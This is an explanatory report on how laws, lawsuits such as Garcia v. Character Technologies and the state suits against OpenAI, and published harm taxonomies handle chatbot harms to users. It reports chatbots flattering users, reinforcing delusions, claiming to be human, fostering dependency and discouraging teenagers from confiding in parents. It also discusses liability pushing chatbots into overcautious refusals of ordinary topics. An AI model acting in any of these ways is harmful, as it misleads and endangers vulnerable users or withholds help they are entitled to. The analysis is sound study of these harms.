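Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Under the Act as adopted, this requirement applies from 2 August 2026.

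### The harm with the least regulation

The main duties correspond to the four harms as follows:

| Duty | Where | Harm it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | California, New York, EU | False trust | People may know it's AI and still trust it too much |
| Warn that the product may not suit some minors | California | False trust | Doesn't explain the danger |
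| Remind users to take a break | California | Risky defaults | Only known minors, after up to three hours |
| Limit sexual content | California | Risky defaults | Only known minors |
| Refer suicidal users to crisis services | California, New York | Missing human help | The user still has to make contact |
| Publish a suicide protocol and report referrals | California | Missing human help | Doesn't reveal how many users the company missed |
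| Don't exploit certain vulnerabilities | EU | Harmful personalisation | Strict conditions and a short list of vulnerabilities |

Personalisation is the least regulated of the four in these American laws. New York's law applies to chatbots that hold sustained, personalised conversations, but neither of its two main requirements limits personalisation. SB 243 doesn't restrict what a chatbot can remember about a user or how it can use that information.

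Privacy laws fill part of this gap by regulating how companies collect and share data. But they often rely on consent, which does little to protect someone like Michael Lines, who says he told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder himself.

Lawmakers pay more attention to missing human help, but the help they require goes no further than a referral. Neither state requires the kind of review that might have led someone to contact Adam Raine's parents.

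### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits can challenge designs that no chatbot law mentions. In product liability cases, the injured person argues that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. These rules developed for physical products such as cars and water heaters, so a court first has to decide whether a chatbot app counts as a product.

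Megan Garcia raised this question after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. By her account, he became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about Character.AI, blamed social media.

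In February 2024, Sewell's parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with a character he believed he loved. The character asked him to "come home". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed, including some against Google, which had supplied Character.AI with computing services.

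Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She compared the case to a Florida one in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, as were Garcia's complaints that Character.AI didn't confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and didn't let users exclude indecent content.

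Judge Conway's distinction is similar to the fixed-model test, since a company can add an age check without changing the model. Her distinction works less well for sycophancy, which a company trains into the model but users encounter as words. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff could argue the same about almost anything a chatbot writes, so later courts will probably need a narrower rule.

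The companies' other main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judge Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the companies had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words from a language model are expressive. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that when a company leaves a decision to an AI system, no human may have chosen to express anything.

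This part of the ruling is open to challenge. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it. People read a chatbot's answers for their ideas, and a government that could ban answers it disliked would threaten readers' freedom even though no human wrote the answers. But even if chatbot output counts as speech, that may not protect a company from every claim about age checks or missing safeguards.

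Judge Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, a defendant is normally responsible for someone's suicide only if it had a duty to prevent the death, as a hospital may have towards a patient in its custody. Character.AI never had custody of Sewell, but the judge reasoned that the company had created a foreseeable risk and could control it.

The case later settled, so no jury decided whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts can follow Judge Conway's reasoning, but they don't have to.

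### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Raines, Florida and eight other states have combined several legal theories in their suits against OpenAI:

| Legal theory | What the plaintiff argues | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, and this caused the injury | The Raines, Florida |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI didn't adequately warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about | The Raines, Florida |
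| Negligence | OpenAI didn't take reasonable care | The Raines, Florida |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The Raines, Florida, the eight states |
| Public nuisance | ChatGPT harmed public health | Florida |

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), has ten counts and also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida wants damages, an order to stop the practices it objects to, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law.

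The complaint covers all four harms to some extent. Florida alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it wasn't, and gave it human characteristics to win users' trust. The state objects that memory was on by default and drew people further into conversations. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing of serious failures, that would be a fairly ordinary deception case. Florida also claims that the chatbot's use of first-person pronouns is a false representation. This claim is weaker, because few people would conclude from the word "I" that a human was typing.

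The design defect claim also needs more detail. Florida argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without its "harm-causing features", which gives engineers little guidance on what to change. The Raines' lawyers argue more specifically that ChatGPT could have ended conversations about suicide.

In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for an order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

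On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their central argument is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to build users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends.

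The states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, stronger user protections, penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until companies can show it is aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with the harm to consumers and may distract from the stronger claims.

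OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. That timing could weaken the case for ordering new safeguards, but it wouldn't excuse earlier deception. Common Sense Media's tests give the states some reason to doubt that the new protections are enough.

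These suits are at an early stage, and the Raine case was still unresolved in early December. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI is trying to dismiss three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot. The second argument is a good defence if ChatGPT only repeated facts that anyone could find in a library, but a much weaker one if it encouraged the gunman, as one of the plaintiffs alleges.

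### The difficulty of proving causation

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a chatbot's users would have had a psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and that the chatbot's design causes another 400. The share of episodes due to the chatbot is:

400 ÷ (1,000 + 400) ≈ 29%

In this example the company has seriously harmed 400 people, but none of them could win with statistics alone, because any given episode probably had another cause. The chatbot would have to more than double the number of episodes to have caused over 50% of them.

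A transcript in which a chatbot talks someone out of asking for help is much stronger evidence of what caused harm in an individual case than an average across all users. Courts may also accept that a product was a substantial factor in an injury even if it was not the only cause. In the Raine case, a jury would still have to weigh the transcript against Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

Consumer protection suits partly avoid the problem of proving why a particular person died. To show deception under Florida's law, the state has to prove that a claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, and it can do that with OpenAI's advertisements and internal documents. But the penalties may have little connection to the amount of harm, and money that goes to a state may never reach the families.

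SB 243 also makes causation a little easier for some plaintiffs to prove, because it specifies which safeguard a company should have had. They still have to show that they were injured because the company didn't have it.

### Free speech and design duties

A law that bars chatbots from writing certain things is more likely to restrict speech than one that requires companies to check ages or keep records. SB 243 does both. Its requirement to prevent content about suicide and self-harm is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, especially if companies respond by refusing to discuss *Hamlet* or help a grieving person write about a friend's death. Lawyers for Character.AI's developers warned of such a "chilling effect" in the Garcia case, according to an article from the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

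Lawsuits could push companies to make chatbots too cautious, because a company can face a lawsuit over one harmful answer but probably won't face one over many useless ones. A judge or jury that considers only the harmful conversation may also overlook what users would lose if chatbots became more cautious.

Duties about memory, break reminders and human review interfere much less with what anyone can say or read. For example, a rule that made companies test whether their alerts reach parents wouldn't remove any ideas from a chatbot's answers. Current state laws also require the least in these areas, so lawmakers could do more there with less risk of losing in court.

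### What disclosure can change

Laws in California, New York and the EU share one duty, to disclose that a chatbot is AI, and it's probably the least effective against false trust. Allan Brooks knew that ChatGPT was software when he believed its false promises, and warning labels did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the experiment that tested them.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human may help a child who doesn't know. Garcia alleges that her son believed the chatbot character he talked to was real, and that many characters insisted they were people when users asked. Preventing chatbots from claiming to be human would do more good than a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen, and companies could easily test for such claims before release.

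Disclosure to the public may work better than disclosure to users. If California published each company's referral rate, journalists and parents could compare products, and a company with a poor rate would have a reason to improve even if its users never read the rates.

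## How published taxonomies and incident records classify these harms

Comparing companies, or finding out which harms are growing, requires agreed categories and a way to count cases. Most of the many published taxonomies of AI harm include false trust and lost privacy. Missing human help hardly appears in them, although it occurs in cases as different as Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI and the alerts that never reached parents.

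### What each taxonomy sorts

The broadest scheme is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which combines other people's classifications of AI risk into a common one. It began with 43 documents and by March 2025 covered 65 documents and 1,612 risks. It classifies each risk by cause and by subject. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release. The subject scheme has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

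One subdomain of the repository, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers both excessive trust and emotional dependence. Another covers privacy, including correct guesses about sensitive facts. Neither defaults nor missing human help has a subdomain. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the original documents presented them, so the repository omits anything those documents overlooked. Privacy came up in 59% of the documents and overreliance in 32%, but these percentages measure how many documents discuss a risk, not how common it is.

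In *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), Chandra, Naik and colleagues report a 2024 survey of 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. From 290 usable accounts, most of them about ChatGPT, they listed 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. They then checked the lists in workshops with seven people who had similar experience.

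The best feature of this taxonomy is that it lists contexts separately from behaviours, because the same answer can hurt one person and not another, as in the example of the rower and the person with anorexia. It groups the behaviours under four headings: harmful content, manipulation, violations of trust and safety, and inappropriate delivery. It has no separate heading for failing to bring in a human.

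In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) classify product features. They describe 18 traits, four in detail, and propose links from the traits to causes such as commercial incentives and to harms such as reduced autonomy. The traits relevant here include sycophancy, a memory that never fades, and "unconditional amiability" (always liking the user). The researchers drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and included any they considered plausibly harmful. Fiction is weak evidence of harm, but they present the links as hypotheses for others to test.

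Their definition of harm is close to the fixed-model test. A companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, a product that alerts nobody harms a user whom a better product would have helped, but none of the 18 traits is about missing human help.

In *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed academic and news sources from 2024 and 2025 and identified eleven groups of harm, including data exploitation, emotional manipulation, financial exploitation, overdependency, and physical or psychological harm. The list works well as a set of warnings but would be awkward for counting cases, because it mixes chatbot behavior, such as emotional manipulation, with effects on people, such as psychological harm. A single case could easily fall into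 both groups.

The taxonomy in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by separating 14 user behaviours from 35 harms. The behaviours come from 44 papers on chatbot use, and the harms come from 69 papers on human and artificial relationships. Nguyen, Li and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but a harm appeared in only 10.5%.

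The 63.2% is weak evidence of harm because the two most common behaviours, telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, are what these apps are for. More worrying behaviours were rare. In five conversations, users indicated that they needed other people less, and one conversation contained a sign that the user was returning compulsively. The behaviours were also concentrated among a few people, with five conversations containing about 60% of the messages that showed any.

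The five taxonomies place the four harms as follows:

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | False trust | Risky defaults | Harmful personalisation | Missing human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks described in earlier documents | Overreliance and unsafe use | No category | Compromise of privacy | No category |
| Chandra and colleagues | AI behaviours, impacts and users' contexts | Closest heading is manipulation | No heading | Vulnerability counts as context | No heading |
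| Knox and colleagues | Design traits | Sycophancy, amiability, persuasiveness | No trait | Persistent exact memory | No trait |
| Markham and colleagues | A mixture of causes and effects | False information, overdependency | No group | Data exploitation, emotional manipulation | No group |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Users' behaviours, and harms | Trust in and deference to the AI | No code | Privacy violation | No code |

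Defaults are missing from these schemes because most of them classify harms by effect, and a default is a cause. If someone accidentally published a medical question on Meta's Discover page, the case would be classified as a privacy harm, and the record would not mention the Share button that led to it.

Missing human help is hard to classify because it is a failure to act. Researchers usually look at what a chatbot wrote or how a user felt, which doesn't cover a phone call that nobody made. The missing call doesn't appear in a transcript either. Nguyen and colleagues had a code for privacy violations but found no instances, probably because people rarely learn of a leak while they are chatting. Similarly, researchers who read only the conversation can't tell whether anyone at the company also read it.

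The taxonomies also include harms that the World Economic Forum's list leaves out, such as exposure to sexual content and damage to critical thinking. One trait that Knox and colleagues list is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company withdraws a companion its users have grown attached to. This is a harm of the product, since it can occur even when the model works perfectly.

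### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents from three public collections in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. It classifies each incident by the single failure most directly involved in the harm.

| Type of main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% |
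| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The researchers labelled 146 of the 779 deployment failures "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", meaning that someone relied too much on a system or was misled by its human-like design. These make up 11% of all the incidents, and in 49 of the 146 the harm to the child was mainly psychological. The label covers both something a user does and something a designer does, so the figure can't show which was more common.

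These results give some support to Callegari and Kingery's complaint that safety work focuses too much on models. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues attributed the failure to the setting, because the same answers might have been fine for adults. But coders had to infer the main failure from news reports and legal documents, which rarely reveal much about how a model works. On a sample of 150 incidents, two coders scored 0.67 for agreement about failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

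The incidents involve robotaxis, facial recognition and social media feeds as well as chatbots. About a third involve the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through fake images. The 11% is therefore not the share of chatbot incidents that involve overreliance.

The rule that each incident is assigned one main failure is particularly unhelpful for studying escalation to a person. Jiao and colleagues examine three incidents in detail, and in two of them a person should have stepped in. They label Sewell Setzer's death as overreliance or misleading design, and note that the product didn't direct him to crisis help. In the other incident, a school's AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They label this a reliability failure and note that no human checked the alarm first. In both cases they treat the absence of a person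 as a contributing factor, which their totals don't include.

The main failure label closest to missing human help is "inadequate oversight". The three largest labels cover 771 of the 779 deployment failures, so inadequate oversight can account for eight at most. Human help may also have been missing in incidents with other labels.

### Complaints on Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, built a taxonomy from people's complaints about AI. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The model then grouped the complaints into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing scheme.

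This taxonomy does have a place for missing human help, which suggests that users notice the problem more than experts do. The figures for the most relevant subcategories are:

| Subcategory | Posts | Share of all 575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | 6.3% |
| No human recourse, appeal or customer support | 22,796 | 4.0% |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 | 3.3% |
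| Grief over a lost AI companion | 8,477 | 1.5% |
| Severe mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | 0.9% |

The human recourse subcategory covers disputes, such as a banned account that no staff member will review. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada would fit there, but a post about a suicidal user whom nobody contacted would probably go under mental health crises. So even here, escalation gaps are split between two subcategories, and the mental health one doesn't separate a lack of human help from other problems in a crisis.

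When Rowe and colleagues compared their scheme with the MIT repository, they matched the subcategory for human recourse with the subdomains for loss of human agency and lack of transparency. Neither subdomain fits well. Someone who can't reach anyone at their bank may understand why it charged a late fee and still need a person to cancel it.

Reddit posts can reveal a new harm quickly. Posts about grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. These increases were visible within days, while an expert review would have taken months. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent category for this grief in any of the expert taxonomies they examined.

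The numbers are rough. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had kept, only about 35 described harm from AI. If that rate holds, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe such harm. User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts, and much of it was about routine annoyances.

### Why the counts aren't rates

The number of reports in any of these collections depends on three things:

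reports = people using the product × share of them harmed × share of harms reported

A collection of incidents shows only how many harms were reported. To work out how common a harm is, someone would also need the number of users and the share of harms that people report, and that share is almost never available.

The share of cases that get reported can vary greatly between kinds of harm. If one kind happens 1,000 times a year and reaches the news one time in ten, while another happens 100,000 times a year and reaches the news one time in 10,000, the record would contain 100 reports of the first and only 10 of the second, even though the second is 100 times as common.

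News outlets are probably more likely to report a death linked to a chatbot than a teenager slowly losing touch with friends. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that slow harms such as dependency are likely to be undercounted. About 86% of their incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which gathers them from news outlets, so a rise in the count may partly reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. A single product can also generate many reports, and different collections may record related events separately.

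Reddit has other biases. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they choose what to complain about. First-hand complaints leave out harms that killed the user or that the user never noticed, such as misleading chatbot advice about stomach pain, and may leave out harms that people are ashamed to describe.

Overlapping labels make comparisons harder still. Rowe and colleagues let the model put a post in several categories, about 1.6 on average, so the shares add up to well over 100%. A harm that people tend to mention along with others will therefore seem larger than it would if each post counted once. Jiao and colleagues use a single label, which avoids double counting but records only one failure even when there were several.

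Incident records leave out safe use. If an app has a million safe conversations and ten harmful ones, an incident record contains only the ten. Experiments on overreliance can produce a rate because researchers also count the times people rejected bad advice. Nguyen and colleagues' data included ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, so their 10.5% figure is more informative than a collection of complaints. But it comes from 12 conversations, and people willing to donate their chats may differ from those who aren't. The researchers warn against treating their figures as estimates of prevalence.

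The counts are still useful for some purposes. A sudden rise in the Reddit count after a product update is a good reason to investigate the update, and 146 incidents of overreliance or misleading design are enough to show that the problem exists.

### One incident under three schemes

The following incident is invented. A 16-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot every night for three months. It has stored in its memory that her parents are separating. She says that nobody understands her as well as it does, and it replies that she doesn't need her friends when she has it. One Friday night she writes that she can't go on. The chatbot answers kindly and shows a helpline number, which she doesn't call. A classifier flags the message, but alerts to parents are off by default, and a reviewer doesn't open the case until Monday. By then she is in hospital after a suicide attempt.

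All four harms are present, but three of the schemes above would explain the incident quite differently:

| Scheme | Likely label | Apparent cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | High attachment anxiety, a trait that discourages other relationships | The chatbot's possessive character | Rewrite the character so that it encourages her to see friends |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Exclusivity claims, with distress and dependency as harms | Her growing reliance on the chatbot | Notice the pattern early and suggest other sources of support |
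| Jiao and colleagues | Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design | A human-like companion offered to a minor | Turn companion features off for minors, judge whole conversations and require escalation |

Each explanation is reasonable, and each remedy might have helped. But a company that used Knox and colleagues' scheme would send the case to the people who write its characters, who could fix the possessive replies without learning that the flag went unread all weekend. Under Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, a label that describes the girl's behaviour can make the incident look like her problem, even though the researchers don't blame users and recommend changes to the product.

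Jiao and colleagues' scheme comes closest to covering the delay, because they recommended mandatory escalation after Sewell Setzer's death. But their totals would still count this incident only as overreliance or misleading design. Another coder might reasonably choose inadequate oversight, since the unread flag was the last failure before the girl was hurt. Across a hundred similar incidents, that choice would move every case from one total to another, and could lead a government to fund age checks one year and reviewers the next.

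A better record would list every step that failed and let the reader choose the main cause. Jiao and colleagues want companies to be required to report incidents involving children, with standard details such as the child's age group and where the product was in use. None of their suggested details cover human help. Adding the time when the product first detected a warning sign and the time when a person first responded would fill most of this gap. The company would already have both times in its logs, and in this case they would show a delay from Friday night to Monday.
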